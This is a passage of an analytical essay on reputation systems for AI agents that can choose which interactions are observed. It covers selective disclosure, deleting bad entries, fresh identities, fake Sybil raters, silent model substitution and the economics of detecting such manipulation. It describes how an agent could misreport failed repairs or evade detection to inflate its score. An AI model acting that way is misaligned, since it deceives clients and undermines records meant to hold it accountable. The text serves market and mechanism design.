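# Reputation systems for AI agents that choose which of their interactions are observed

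## What a reputation record is and who controls it

A reputation system collects reports about how people, firms or programs have behaved, combines them, and passes the results on to anyone who may deal with those parties next. The idea took its present form in the early years of online trade. *Reputation Systems* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2000) described such systems, with the auction site eBay as its main case. After each sale on eBay, the buyer and the seller could rate each other +1, 0 or −1, and the site displayed every user's running total beside their screen name. A buyer could check the total before sending money to a seller they had never met and would probably never buy from again.

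AI agents are programs, usually built around a language model, that carry out tasks on someone's behalf with little supervision. When one agent hires another it has never dealt with, the people behind the hiring agent can use ratings of the other agent's earlier work to judge whether it will do the job well. But the rated agent often influences which of its interactions others see. It can send risky jobs through channels that keep no ratings, talk clients out of complaining, abandon a name with a bad history, or invent customers. Long before AI agents began to trade, economists studied how much a careful reader can still learn from such ratings in ordinary markets, and whether sellers still have a reason to do good work.

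An entry is a report on a single interaction, such as a client's rating of a finished job. The entries that others can see form the agent's record. A score is a number or grade that somebody computes from the record. The client deals with the agent, relies on its record and may add to it. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and gains from what it does.

Computing a score discards information, and different formulas can rank the same agents differently. In 2000 eBay displayed positive ratings minus negative ones, while Amazon displayed an average. A newcomer with 10 good entries and no bad ones would trail a veteran with 480 good and 20 bad by 10 to 460 on eBay's formula, but would lead by 100% to 96% on the share of good entries. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, avoid this problem in their model of agent markets by tracking both the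 level of a reputation (how good the ratings are) and its maturity (how much evidence supports them). A high level attracts more business when the record is also mature, and an agent with perfect ratings but no evidence behind them attracts none.

### The two jobs of a record

Clients read records because they cannot see a seller's skill in advance or watch the seller work. *Seller Reputation* (Bar-Isaac and Tadelis, 2008) illustrates both problems with a company that hires a consultant. The consultant may lack skill, which the company cannot see before hiring. This hidden information leads to adverse selection, in which clients who cannot tell good sellers from bad ones refuse to pay a good seller's price, and the good sellers leave. Even a skilled consultant may slack off, because the company cannot watch the work. This is hidden action, and economists call the resulting temptation moral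 hazard.

When clients are unsure of a seller's skill, they use past results to learn what kind of seller it is, and its reputation is their belief about that. When they are unsure of its effort, there may be nothing to learn about the seller's nature. Its reputation is then their belief about what it will find worthwhile to do, and it works hard because clients would take their business elsewhere after a bad result.

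A record is informative if it should change a rational reader's estimate of how the agent will behave. This requires that good and bad agents tend to end up with different records. If both have the same praise, clients learn nothing from it. A record also gives an agent a reason to behave well if bad work today changes what later clients read, and those clients act on the change. A record can inform clients without motivating the agent, or motivate the agent without revealing what it is like. For example, past results from an agent whose quality never varies help clients choose, but give the agent no reason to behave better. If all agents are equally able and equally selfish, a record has no differences between them to reveal, but the prospect of losing clients can still keep every agent honest.

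Accuracy also trades off against resistance to cheating. Tang (2008), in *Informativeness and Incentive Compatibility for Reputation Systems*, considered separately how well a ranking exposes bad dealers and how well it resists manipulation by dealers, and found that rankings that did better on one tended to do worse on the other. Using more of the available reports gives a designer a fuller picture but gives dealers more to tamper with.

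It is hard to establish how much a reputation system improves a real market by driving out bad sellers and how much by improving sellers' conduct. In May 2008 eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings on buyers, so that buyers could complain without fear of retaliation. Two research teams agree that the market improved after the change but disagree about why. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, followed about 15,000 eBay users around the change. Buyers' satisfaction rose while sellers left the market at the same rate as before, so they concluded that existing sellers had improved their conduct. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan, in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, attributed 49% to 77% of the improvement to reduced adverse selection. Part of the disagreement is probably because Hui's team included bad sellers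 who stayed on eBay but lost market share, and exit rates don't capture them.

### An agent that sells code repairs

For example, a client sends a faulty program to an AI agent that repairs software, and the agent returns a patch. On each job, the agent delivers either high quality, by running a capable model and testing the patch, or low quality, by running a cheaper model and skipping the tests. The client decides whether to trust the agent before the job, and the quality becomes known only afterward. A client who trusts the agent gives it a large job and installs the patch unchecked. A client who doesn't trust it buys only a small repair, which still gives later clients some work to learn from.

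Economists call this a product-choice game. The payoffs below come from Pei's *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023), where a firm sells to a series of consumers. Each cell lists the agent's payoff first and the client's second.

| | Client trusts | Client does not trust |
|---|---|---|
| **High quality** | 1, 1 | −b, x |
| **Low quality** | 1 + b, −x | 0, 0 |

Here b is the cost of delivering high quality, and x is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how cautious the client is. The probability of high quality is p. A client who trusts the agent expects a payoff of p − (1 − p)x, which equals p − x + px. A client who does not trust it expects px. The px terms cancel, so trusting the agent is worthwhile only if p is at least x.

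Delivering low quality saves the agent b whatever the client does. If the two meet only once and nobody else hears about it, the agent delivers low quality, the client expects this, and both get 0 although each could have had 1. Zero is also the agent's minmax payoff, the amount it can secure even when clients never trust it.

The example uses b = 0.5, x = 0.5 and δ = 0.95 throughout. High quality costs the agent 0.5 per job, compared with a profit of 1 on a trusted job done well. Clients trust the agent if they think a good repair is at least as likely as a bad one. The discount factor δ is the weight the agent gives to the next period's payoff relative to this period's. Pei calculates it by multiplying the seller's patience by the chance that the seller is still in business next period. If the agent discounted the future only because it might go out of business, δ = 0.95 would mean an expected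 life of 20 jobs.

Suppose the record is complete, with every job entered, and clients never again trust an agent with a bad entry. Honest work then earns 1 per job indefinitely, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 today. Cutting corners earns 1.5 once and nothing afterwards, so the agent would give up 19 in future profit to gain an extra 0.5 now. It would stay honest at any δ above one third, so at 0.95 it is easily patient enough for reputation to work. If reputation fails in this example, the cause is therefore a problem with the record rather than the agent's impatience.

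The same client can face hidden information. Suppose, for illustration, that quality depends only on how the operator built the agent. Careful agents make up 30% of the market and repair well nine times in ten. The rest are careless and repair well three times in ten. Without a record, the client puts the chance of a good repair at 0.48, just under the cutoff, and does not trust the agent. Provided the job was picked at random, one good entry raises the estimate to 0.64, which is enough for the client to trust the agent, and one bad entry lowers it to 0.33.

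### Four kinds of control

In practice the rated agent, or its operator, may have a hand in the picking. It has four ways to do so.

An agent can choose clients or venues where nobody keeps a record. The repair agent might take routine jobs on a marketplace with ratings and do its riskier work by private arrangement. The same gap can arise without the seller planning it. Resnick and colleagues report that Amazon at first let sellers import their eBay ratings, until eBay objected that the ratings were its property. After that, a seller's record on one site did not appear on the other. They also observed that where rating is optional, a seller who signs up for it is probably better than average, even before receiving any ratings.

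Sellers can suppress entries later, after a job has gone badly. Pei's examples are sellers who pay customers to delete negative reviews or threaten to sue them for defamation. An agent that keeps its own record doesn't need to do either, because it can withhold bad entries. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, propose that a marketplace issue signed credentials for completed work, which the selling agent stores and presents to future buyers. The buyer can check the signature on each credential, but can't tell from the signatures which credentials the seller withheld or which jobs never earned one.

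An operator can also abandon the identity and return under a new name, which economists call whitewashing. Gatta and colleagues contrast this with keeping the damaged name. An agent that keeps its name has a worse score but retains the depth of its record, and changing names erases both. For the repair agent, a new name would shrink the lost profit from 19 to whatever it forgoes while that name is unproven.

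Finally, the operator can invent interactions. It sets up several identities that appear unrelated, usually called Sybil identities, has them buy repairs from its own agent, and posts praise in their names. Several sellers can get a similar result by agreeing to rate one another well.

An agent can hide true information by choosing unrecorded venues, suppressing entries or abandoning an identity, but whatever remains visible is still true. It can also forge information by inventing interactions or paying an unhappy client to write praise. Pei lets the seller erase reviews but not rewrite them, arguing that an unhappy customer is easier to silence than to persuade to write praise. Hiding and forging require different remedies. A client's signature makes it harder to alter what the client wrote, but it doesn't help when the client never filed a report.

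Hiding results can make a record nearly worthless, even if every entry in it is genuine. Suppose each agent in the earlier market of careful and careless agents completes ten jobs and then shows the client one of its choice. A careful agent will almost certainly have a good repair to show, and a careless agent will have one with a probability of 97%. A client who sees the good repair should therefore raise the estimate from 0.480 to only 0.484, which is still too low for trust.

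*Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Friedman, Resnick and Sami, 2007) classifies the problems differently, listing whitewashing, phantom feedback from fake identities, and a lack of effort or honesty among those who give feedback. The last is a failure by clients, and it can distort a record even when the rated agent has not interfered with it.

### How AI agents find, pay and rate one another

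The protocols for trade between agents are recent. Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets an agent publish a card that describes its services, and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol gives agents a standard way to call outside tools. x402, introduced in May 2025, lets a program pay for a web request as it makes it, using digital tokens pegged to the dollar. ERC-8004, proposed in August 2025 for the Ethereum blockchain, adds public registries for agents' identities and clients' feedback. Under ERC-8183, proposed in February 2026, a client deposits the fee in advance and an evaluator decides whether it goes to the provider or back to the client.

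A client's agent that needs a repair could therefore search the registry, read the feedback on a few candidates, deposit a fee, receive the patch and post a rating, all without a person taking part. Most current payments are for much smaller things. In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted 11.64 million x402 payments from 16,892 buyers to 84,314 sellers on one network, Base, over the 30 days to early August 2026. The average payment was 5.5 cents. At that price no person will write a considered review, so any ratings will have to come from software.

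Hidden information and hidden action both carry over to this market. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, a study from December 2025, gives each agent an ability that clients cannot observe, and lists saving on computing costs as a possible form of shirking. It also treats whether an AI agent can be said to shirk at all as an open debate. The answer matters less for reputation than one might expect, because the operator picks the model, sets the computing budget and keeps what it saves. The payoffs in the repair game can therefore be the operator's even if the agent has no interests of its own.

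For a reputation record, the most familiar difference between an AI agent and a human seller is that the agent can get a new identity at almost no cost. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes a person's identity as a legal construct that developed alongside trade and cities, and notes that AI agents have no equivalent yet. Gatta and colleagues distinguish protocol identity, a persistent entry in a registry, from economic identity, a link to someone who bears the consequences. ERC-8004 supplies only protocol identity. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation under ERC-8004 at 5.5 cents on Ethereum and under half a cent on two other networks.

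An operator can also run a thousand exact copies of a repair agent. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) points out that a copy can inherit an agent's competence without its account or contractual history, and that an agent may exist for only one task. If clients know that two agents are copies, a record of one is excellent evidence about the other, better than any reference for a human worker. Otherwise, an operator can spread its failures over many names and advertise the copy that happened to do well. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) warns of swarms of cloned agents that evade reputation systems in this way.

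The model behind an agent can also change overnight while the name stays the same. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited unofficial resellers of access to language models and found widespread substitution, including a service sold as GPT-5 whose answers matched GLM-4-9B, a far cheaper model. A seller can also serve only a fraction of requests with the cheaper model and bill for the expensive one, which is almost exactly the low-quality choice in the repair game. No single answer reveals the switch, but statistical tests over many answers can. When one request in ten was substituted, the test in *API-TAIL* (2026) detected it with a probability of at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, while wrongly flagging honest services at most 6.9% of the time. A client who buys one repair cannot run such a test and may, in good faith, praise a job that the agent did cheaply.

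An old record can therefore be accurate in every entry but describe a model the agent no longer uses. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes that an agent's identity link its operator, service address, model or software version, payment authority, permitted tasks and past behaviour. A client could then see that the repair agent changed its model last night and decide how much weight to give its earlier entries.

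## Reading a record from which entries may be missing

A client about to hire the repair agent sees only the entries the agent has chosen to show. For now, we assume that every entry is genuine, the agent's quality is fixed and the client decides only once, so the client's only problem is what to believe. It should draw conclusions from missing entries as well as visible ones, and how much it can conclude depends mostly on whether it knows what the agent could have shown.

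### Why hiding can fail

According to an early argument in economics, known as unravelling, a seller who can conceal facts but can't lie about them will end up revealing even the bad ones. Grossman made this argument in 1981 in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, as did Milgrom the same year in *Good News and Bad News*.

Suppose five repair agents have each completed 20 jobs, and clients know this. The agents succeeded on 20, 18, 16, 14 and 12 of them. Each agent can prove its number of successes or stay silent, and clients pay more to agents they expect to do better. If all five stayed silent, clients would expect the average, 16. The agents with 18 and 20 would then gain by publishing. Once they publish, the silent agents average 14, so the agent with 16 also does better to publish. The two still silent average 13, so the agent with 14 publishes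 too. Only the agent with 12 is left, and clients can work out its number without seeing it.

Milgrom's proof uses averages instead of going agent by agent. A seller has data about a product and may report it precisely, vaguely or not at all, but every report must be true. The seller could always report everything, so the report it chooses must leave the buyer with an estimate of the product's quality at least as high as the full data would. But a rational buyer's estimates are right on average. If vague reports made the estimate too high in some cases, they would have to make it too low in others, and in those cases the seller would have reported everything instead. So the buyer always reaches the estimate that the full data would support, which requires assuming the worst that is consistent with the report.

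Real buyers may not be suspicious enough of missing entries. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game in which one player had private information and decided whether to share it with another. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and these expectations were accurate on average. Receivers mostly acted on their stated beliefs, but without repeated feedback, many were not suspicious enough of missing information.

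If clients in the example took silence to mean the average of 16, the agents with 12 and 14 could stay silent and be overpaid for as long as clients kept making the mistake. A client that buys one cheap repair from each agent gets little feedback that might correct it. If the client is a program, its operator can build in the right amount of suspicion from the start, but the program would still need to know what each agent could have shown. Milgrom's argument assumes the buyer knows this. He acknowledged that the buyer in his model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggested treating N as a random number that the buyer can't check, but did not pursue the idea.

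### When silence has an innocent explanation

Dye (1985) modeled a problem of this kind in company disclosure, where the manager may have no information to report. *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2015) gives a simple version in which a professor negotiates a salary with a dean who wants to pay what the professor is worth. Half of such professors have no evidence of their worth and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have evidence that they are worth 90. The remaining quarter have evidence, such as a rejection letter from a journal, that they are worth only 30.

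Professors with good evidence show it and get 90. Those with bad evidence stay silent, and the dean can't distinguish them from professors who have nothing to show. The dean therefore pays every silent professor the average worth of the two groups:

(50% × 60 + 25% × 30) / 75% = 50

A professor who hides bad evidence is paid 50 instead of 30. This comes at the expense of professors with no evidence, who are also paid 50 although they are worth 60. They would like to prove that they are hiding nothing but cannot, so the unravelling stops with both groups paid the same.

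A newly created repair agent has no record to show, like the professor with no evidence, so an agent with a string of failures can hide its record and pass for new. This works better when more agents are actually new. Suppose 10% of agents had no history, half the rest had good records worth 90, and the other half had bad records worth 30. Clients should value an agent that shows no record at about 35. If 90% had no history, they should value it at about 58. Agent markets are probably closer to the second case, because new agents cost almost nothing to create.

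When evidence can take many values, sellers in Dye's model disclose it only if it is above a cutoff, which equals the price buyers pay a seller who discloses nothing. If agents' worth were spread evenly from 0 to 120 and half the agents had no evidence, the cutoff would be just under 50, and about 41% of the agents with evidence would hide it.

### What the total is worth

An agent with a long history can hide its bad entries in the same way. It shows only the good ones, so the client has to guess how many bad ones there are.

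Suppose half of all repair agents succeed on 90% of jobs and the other half on 60%. An agent shows a client twelve successes and no failures. If the client knows that the agent has completed 20 jobs and would have shown every success it had, the other eight must have been failures. Each success is 1.5 times as likely to come from the stronger type (0.9/0.6), and each failure is four times as likely to come from the weaker type (0.4/0.1). The odds that the agent is the weaker type are therefore 4⁸/1.5¹², or about 505 to 1, even though the client saw only successes.

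Now suppose the client doesn't know the total and thinks any number of jobs from 0 to 40 is equally likely. For each type of agent, it adds up the chance of exactly twelve successes over every possible total. The sum for an agent with success rate p is almost exactly 1/p, which is 1.11 for the stronger type and 1.67 for the weaker. The odds are only 1.5 to 1 in favour of the weaker type, which needs more jobs on average to collect twelve successes, so that twelve is a plausible count under more of the possible totals. Six successes or fifteen would give almost the same odds, so the client learns very little from how many the agent shows.

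| Total jobs | Failures left out | Odds after seeing twelve successes | Chance of the stronger type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 130 to 1 for the stronger | 99% |
| 14 | 2 | 8 to 1 for the stronger | 89% |
| 16 | 4 | 2 to 1 for the weaker | 34% |
| 18 | 6 | 32 to 1 for the weaker | 3% |
| 20 | 8 | 505 to 1 for the weaker | 0.2% |
| Unknown, 0 to 40 | Unknown | 1.5 to 1 for the weaker | 40% |

We can measure the value of knowing the total in the payoffs of the repair game. The client in the running example, with x = 0.5, would trust either type, since both succeed more than half the time. A more cautious client with x = 0.75, perhaps one whose software handles payments, gains 0.15 on average by trusting the stronger type and loses 0.15 by trusting the weaker, compared with not trusting. If this client sees twelve successes and doesn't know the total, it should refuse to trust the agent.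 If it can learn the total first, it should trust the agent only when the total is 15 or less.

Knowing the total number of jobs is worth 0.05 per job to the client, averaged over the totals that could lie behind those twelve successes. Knowing the agent's type would be worth 0.06. The count therefore provides five-sixths of that value, even though it doesn't show how any of the jobs went. A log that numbers every job could supply the count, if the agent can't run jobs outside the log.

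The calculation depends on how many jobs the client thinks the agent might have completed. If the client knew that nearly all agents had completed between 12 and 14 jobs, the 12 successes would be good evidence even without an exact count.

### Choosing the best few, or the starting date

A client may not have time to read a whole record, even if the agent is willing to show it. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only k of the seller's N observations. In equilibrium the seller shows the k most favourable, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. The buyer knows N and isn't fooled, but can still learn less than they would from k observations picked at random.

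How much information the client loses depends on how hard the work is. With the careful and careless agents described earlier, the client learned almost nothing from one good repair chosen from ten. If the two kinds of agent are equally common, a client who guesses the kind from the best of ten jobs is right 51% of the time, compared with 80% for a client who sees one job picked at random.

For very hard work, an agent's best result from ten attempts can be a better guide to its ability than a randomly chosen result. Suppose the stronger of two agents succeeds on 10% of jobs and the weaker on 1%. A randomly chosen job is almost always a failure for either agent, so a client who sees only that result correctly guesses which agent did it about 55% of the time. From the best of ten, the client guesses correctly 78% of the time, because the stronger agent usually has at least one success and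 the weaker usually has none. But the client must know that there were ten attempts. After 1,000 attempts, even the weaker agent would almost certainly have a success, so a leaderboard score picked from an undisclosed number of tries is hard to interpret.

The client is also better off if the agent has less freedom to leave things out. Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, studies hedge funds that trade privately before they take outside money. Investors don't know when the private period began, so the manager can drop the earliest weeks but cannot cut bad weeks out of the middle. An operator who advertises an agent's results "since March" can likewise leave out earlier results but not later ones.

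An agent that must show its most recent jobs without gaps can present twelve successes and no failures only if its last twelve jobs all succeeded. The chance of this is 28% for an agent with a 90% success rate and 0.2% for one with a 60% rate. An agent that can pick individual jobs needs only twelve successes anywhere in its history, which an agent with either success rate will eventually have.

In Jiang's model, each week's return is high or low, and investors care about how far the highs outnumber the lows. Jiang finds that the manager sometimes starts the record earlier than is needed to make that difference largest, and so includes early losses that seem only to hurt. One reason is that when two starting dates give the same difference, the manager picks the earlier one, because a fund with a shorter history could not have produced the longer record. The other is that if every fund with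 more lows than highs from every starting date showed nothing, investors would think so badly of an empty record that a fund with only slightly more lows than highs would do better to show everything. Investors in this model don't mark a fund down for the extra early losses. By the same logic, a few old failures left in an agent's record are not much evidence of candour.

### Whether the client gains by announcing a rule in advance

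A client or a marketplace might hope to do better by committing to a policy before agents decide what to show. For example, it could promise lenient treatment to agents that reveal their failures. Hart and colleagues ask when such a promise helps, and find a large class of situations in which it doesn't. They call these evidence games, and make three main assumptions:

- The agent can show all of its evidence or part of it, but can't forge any. If an agent with one body of evidence can pass for an agent with a second, and the second can pass for a third, then the first can also pass for the third.
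- Every agent wants the highest possible reward, whatever its evidence.
- The client wants the reward to match the agent's worth. Whatever the client believes about the agent, one reward is best, and it does worse the further it moves from that reward in either direction.

Games of this kind can have several equilibria, some of them implausible. In one, no agent ever shows anything, because the client would take even good evidence as a sign that the agent was hiding something bad. Hart and colleagues rule out the implausible equilibria with two small assumptions. The first is that an agent shows everything if it can't do better by showing less. The second is that a client who sees evidence it didn't expect anyone to show takes it as the whole truth. They call an equilibrium that meets both assumptions truth-leaning.

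All truth-leaning equilibria in an evidence game lead to the same rewards, which are also the rewards the client would choose if it could commit to a rule in advance. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (Gieczewski and Titova, 2026) reaches the same outcomes by considering groups of agents that might jointly announce a new way of disclosing, where the client understands exactly which agents would want to join and could do so. No such group can gain by departing from a truth-leaning outcome.

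The example of the professor and the dean shows why commitment doesn't help. To persuade professors to reveal bad evidence, the dean must pay at least as much for bad evidence as for silence. But professors with bad evidence are worth 30 and those with no evidence are worth 60, so any extra pay would go to the less valuable group. If the dean paid 55 for bad evidence and 45 for silence, professors would reveal everything, but the average squared error for professors without good evidence would rise from 200 to about 358.

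Of the professors without good evidence, two-thirds have no evidence and one-third have bad evidence. If the dean pays both groups 50, the average squared error in pay is ⅔ × 10² + ⅓ × 20² = 200. If the dean pays 45 for silence and 55 for bad evidence, it is ⅔ × 15² + ⅓ × 25² ≈ 358. The dean does best by paying both groups 50, the same amount as without any commitment.

Hart and colleagues apply the result to the right to remain silent and conclude that courts should be free to draw adverse inferences from a defendant's silence. By the same reasoning, a marketplace that promised to treat a missing history as neutral would do worse than one that let clients draw their own conclusions.

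Commitment can help when agents with different records want different things. In another of Hart and colleagues' examples, half the professors have no evidence and are worth 60. The others have bad evidence, are worth 30, and want a salary close to 50, because a very high one brings duties they dislike. Without commitment, the dean pays everyone 45 and is off by 15 each time. If the dean promises 75 for silence and 30 for bad evidence, professors with bad evidence reveal it, and the dean is off by 15 only for the others. But the dean must then pay silent professors 75 even when it is clear that they are worth only 60. A similar promise could lead a weak repair agent to reveal its bad record if it would rather avoid large jobs it is likely to fail.

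In *The (No) Value of Commitment*, Hancart (2025) gives a more general condition. When the agent has finitely many strategies, commitment adds nothing if small changes to the best rule cause only small changes in the client's payoff. Hancart also constructs an evidence game in which this condition fails. The client offers a safe, middling reward for showing evidence and a gamble between the worst and best rewards for withholding it. An agent with evidence is indifferent between the two and reveals it, but a slight change to the rule would make it hide the evidence, and the client's payoff would drop sharply.

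Unlike the dean, the repair client can only choose whether or not to trust the agent. Jiang (2020), in *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games*, finds that a truth-leaning equilibrium may not exist when the choice is binary. In Jiang's example, a regulator approves an aircraft design only if the chance that it is good is at least two-thirds. Half of all designs are good. The maker of a bad design has bad test results two-thirds of the time, and all other makers have no evidence to show.

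If makers disclosed all bad results, a silent maker's design would have a 75% chance of being good. The regulator would approve it, so makers would start hiding bad results. If they all hid them, the chance would fall to 50% and the regulator would reject every design. Hiding would then gain nothing and a truth-leaning maker would disclose, so neither pattern is stable. Jiang resolves this by assuming that makers are slightly unsure how strict the regulator is. Hiding then always has some chance of working, so they all hide, and the regulator almost always rejects. It rejects good designs too, because their makers have no way to stand out.

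### Scores that count only detected misconduct

The client often sees a score but not the entries behind it. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Arcaklioglu and Eksin, 2026) models a seller of used phones who knows when a phone is defective and either admits it or describes the phone as excellent. Admitting a defect always raises the seller's honesty score. A lie lowers the score if somebody detects it and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

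Suppose 200 of the repair agent's patches fail the agent's own tests. The agent admits this to the client in 100 cases and passes off the other 100 patches as working. Clients detect one lie in ten. The record then contains 100 honest admissions and 10 lies, which gives an honesty score of 100/110, or 91%, for an agent that lied about half of its failures.

The general formula follows from how the score moves. Let r be the score, u the share of bad cases that the agent misrepresents, and γ the probability that a misrepresentation is detected. After each admission, the score moves a small fraction of the way toward 1, and after each detected lie, it moves the same fraction of the way toward 0. In an average bad case, the upward push is proportional to (1 − u)(1 − r) and the downward push to γur. The score settles where they are equal:

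r = (1 − u) / ((1 − u) + γu)

With u = 0.5 and γ = 0.1, the honesty score approaches 91%. The frequency of bad cases affects only how quickly it approaches that value. The gap between the score and the agent's true honesty is largest when u = 1/(1 + √γ). At γ = 0.1, this happens when the agent lies in 76% of bad cases, which gives it a score of 76% although its true honesty is 24%.

A client who knows γ can undo the inflation. Rearranging the formula gives

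u / (1 − u) = (1/γ) × (1 − r) / r

At a score of 0.91, lies appear to be one-tenth as common as admissions. Dividing this ratio by γ = 0.1 gives one lie per admission, so the client concludes that the agent lies half the time.

The correction makes a large difference to the seller. In Arcaklioglu and Eksin's default case, 30% of phones are good, γ is 0.3, and buyers lose as much from a bad phone as they gain from a good one. When the score adjusts slowly, the seller can sell in up to 42% of periods if buyers take the score at face value, but in only 30% if they correct it. Managing the score carefully gains the seller nothing against buyers who make the correction. The model simply assumes that other buyers take the score at face value, but the laboratory evidence on missing information makes it believable that many people do.

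Arcaklioglu and Eksin treat γ as fixed. They also consider a variant in which only a buyer can discover a lie, so that detection becomes more likely as more people buy. A client could still correct for that if it knew how other buyers behave. It is much harder if the agent controls γ. The repair agent could save its lies for clients who rarely test their software, or for faults that take months to appear. The client then has one equation with two unknowns, and the same score of 0.91 fits very different agents:

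| Detection probability γ | Share of bad cases misrepresented |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 17% |
| 0.1 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 91% |

If the agent keeps lying half the time but cuts γ from 0.1 to 0.01, its score rises to 0.99. A client who still assumes γ = 0.1 would calculate that the agent lies in only 9% of bad cases. As γ approaches zero, the score approaches 1 however often the agent lies, as long as it sometimes tells the truth.

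A guaranteed minimum for γ would at least limit the share of bad cases that an agent with a given score could misrepresent. If outside checks catch at least 5% of lies, an agent with a score of 0.91 misrepresents at most two-thirds of its bad cases. If they catch at least half, the limit falls to 17%.

Knowing the total number of jobs can help even when γ is unknown. Suppose the client knows that the agent took 1,000 jobs and that about 20% of such repairs fail. The client should expect about 200 entries for failed repairs, but finds 110. The missing 90 are undetected lies, and adding the 10 detected ones gives 100 lies in 200 failed repairs. The client gets the correct rate of lying without knowing γ, but only if the agent can't falsify the number of jobs or the failure rate.

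## Whether an agent that can delete bad entries still has reason to behave well

Even if clients correctly account for missing entries, the agent may have no reason to do good work. Suppose the repair agent chooses the quality of each job, knowing that later clients will read the entries it keeps. If the record is complete, one careless job costs it 19 in future profit. If the agent can delete the bad entry, it keeps that profit, and its only remaining reason to do good work is to collect good entries.

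### What a complete record can do

Even a complete record doesn't guarantee good work. If every client expects the agent to cut corners whatever its record shows, honest work gains it nothing, so it cuts corners as they expected. Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, showed that a patient agent can avoid this outcome if clients see even a small chance that it is honest by nature.

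Suppose clients think there is a 1% chance that the agent is honest, meaning that it always delivers high quality, whatever the temptation. A self-interested agent can imitate an honest one. A client refuses to trust the agent only if the client thinks high quality is at most 50% likely. If the agent then delivers high quality anyway, the probability that it is honest at least doubles, because an honest agent was certain to do so. Starting from 1%, six such deliveries raise that probability to at least 64%, and from then on clients must trust the agent.

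An agent that imitates an honest one loses at most 0.5 on each of six jobs and then earns 1 on every job. From here on, payoffs are discounted averages per job, so earning 1 on every job counts as 1 instead of a total of 20. The agent can secure 0.60 at δ = 0.95, 0.91 at δ = 0.99 and 0.99 at δ = 0.999. A patient agent therefore gets almost as much as one that clients know to be honest.

Entries may show only how a job turned out, and careful work sometimes fails. Fudenberg and Levine extended their result to this case in *Maintaining a Reputation When Strategies Are Imperfectly Observed* (1992). They require entries to identify conduct statistically, meaning that high quality must produce a different mix of entries from low quality. Repairs meet this condition if, for example, they succeed nine times in ten when the agent is careful and three times in ten when it is careless.

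The same condition decides whether punishment can work when clients know that the agent is purely self-interested. Let h be the chance that an honest job leaves a bad mark and d the chance that a careless one does. Clients can respond to each bad mark by giving up on the agent for good with some fixed probability. A careless job saves the agent b, so the extra risk it carries, d − h, must cost the agent at least b on average. An honest agent still runs the risk h on every job, which costs it h/(d − h) times as much. With the mildest punishment that works, its average payoff is

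1 − bh/(d − h)

Suppose a bad mark stays on the agent's record with probability h = 0.1 when it behaves honestly and d = 0.7 when it cheats. The agent's payoff is then 0.92, and with a discount factor of δ = 0.95, clients need to abandon it after only about one in 21 bad marks. If h and d are equal, cheating doesn't make a bad mark more likely, so no threat based on those marks can keep the agent honest. An agent that deletes every bad mark without trace makes both probabilities zero, so the threat of losing clients gives it no reason to behave well.

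### Why deletion limits honest work

In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, Pei (2025) worked out the consequences for a large population. In each period, every member meets a new partner and the two play a game such as the prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Each action adds an entry to the player's record, and players can delete any of their own entries before the next meeting. The next partner sees the remaining entries in order, but not how many are missing or how long the player has been active. After each period, a fixed share of players leave for good and are replaced by newcomers with empty records.

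Pei proves an anti-folk theorem. Folk theorems show that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation. In Pei's model, as players' expected lives grow longer while their patience stays the same, the share of meetings in which they cooperate falls to zero in every equilibrium. This holds however patient the players are, and whatever their partners want or can delete.

The proof follows the agent's future value, V, which is the average payoff it can expect from now on given its current record. An agent can always cut corners, delete the resulting entry and face the next client with the record it has now. Its future value therefore never falls. An honest job costs it b today, so the agent does one only if the new entry raises its future value enough to make up for this:

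increase in V ≥ (1 − δ)b/δ

In the repair example, each honest job must raise V by at least 0.05 × 0.5/0.95, or about 0.026. But V must stay between 0, the minmax payoff, and 1.5, which the agent would earn by cheating a trusting client every time. This range allows 1.5/0.026 such increases, so the agent does at most 57 honest jobs on average, however long it stays in business. For an agent with an expected life of 10,000 jobs, this is under 1% of its work.

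The limit becomes less strict as patience grows, because a patient agent will do an honest job for a smaller increase in V. It rises to 297 jobs at δ = 0.99 and 2,997 at δ = 0.999. For a busy software agent, it may rule out very little. For example, an operator might complete 1,000 jobs a day, discount future profit by 10% a year and expect its agent to last a year. Almost all of its discounting then comes from the risk of going out of business, and the limit is about 2.7 times the number of jobs the agent expects to do. The anti-folk theorem is restrictive only when agents last much longer than their operators plan ahead.

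Pei still obtains a limit for patient agents by looking at the whole population. Agents of every age are active at any time, and the youngest are the most numerous, so the share of honest work is highest if all agents do honest jobs first and cheat afterwards. Even then, the share cannot exceed 1 − e⁻³, or about 95%, at any combination of patience and lifespan. The 3 is the range of possible values of V, 1.5, divided by the cost of an honest job, 0.5. This limit is weak, but it rules out a market in which every agent is always honest, whereas a complete record would allow one.

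For the repair game itself, both limits are far too generous. In *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records*, Pei shows that agents never do good work if clients know that every agent is self-interested and if deleting an entry takes less effort than good work. One more good entry can't improve on the record that gives an agent the highest future value, so an agent with that record does poor work and deletes the evidence. Clients expect this and don't trust an agent with that record, so the record is worth nothing. Since no other record is worth more, agents have no reason to earn good entries. The result holds for any level of patience and any lifespan.

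### Where some cooperation survives

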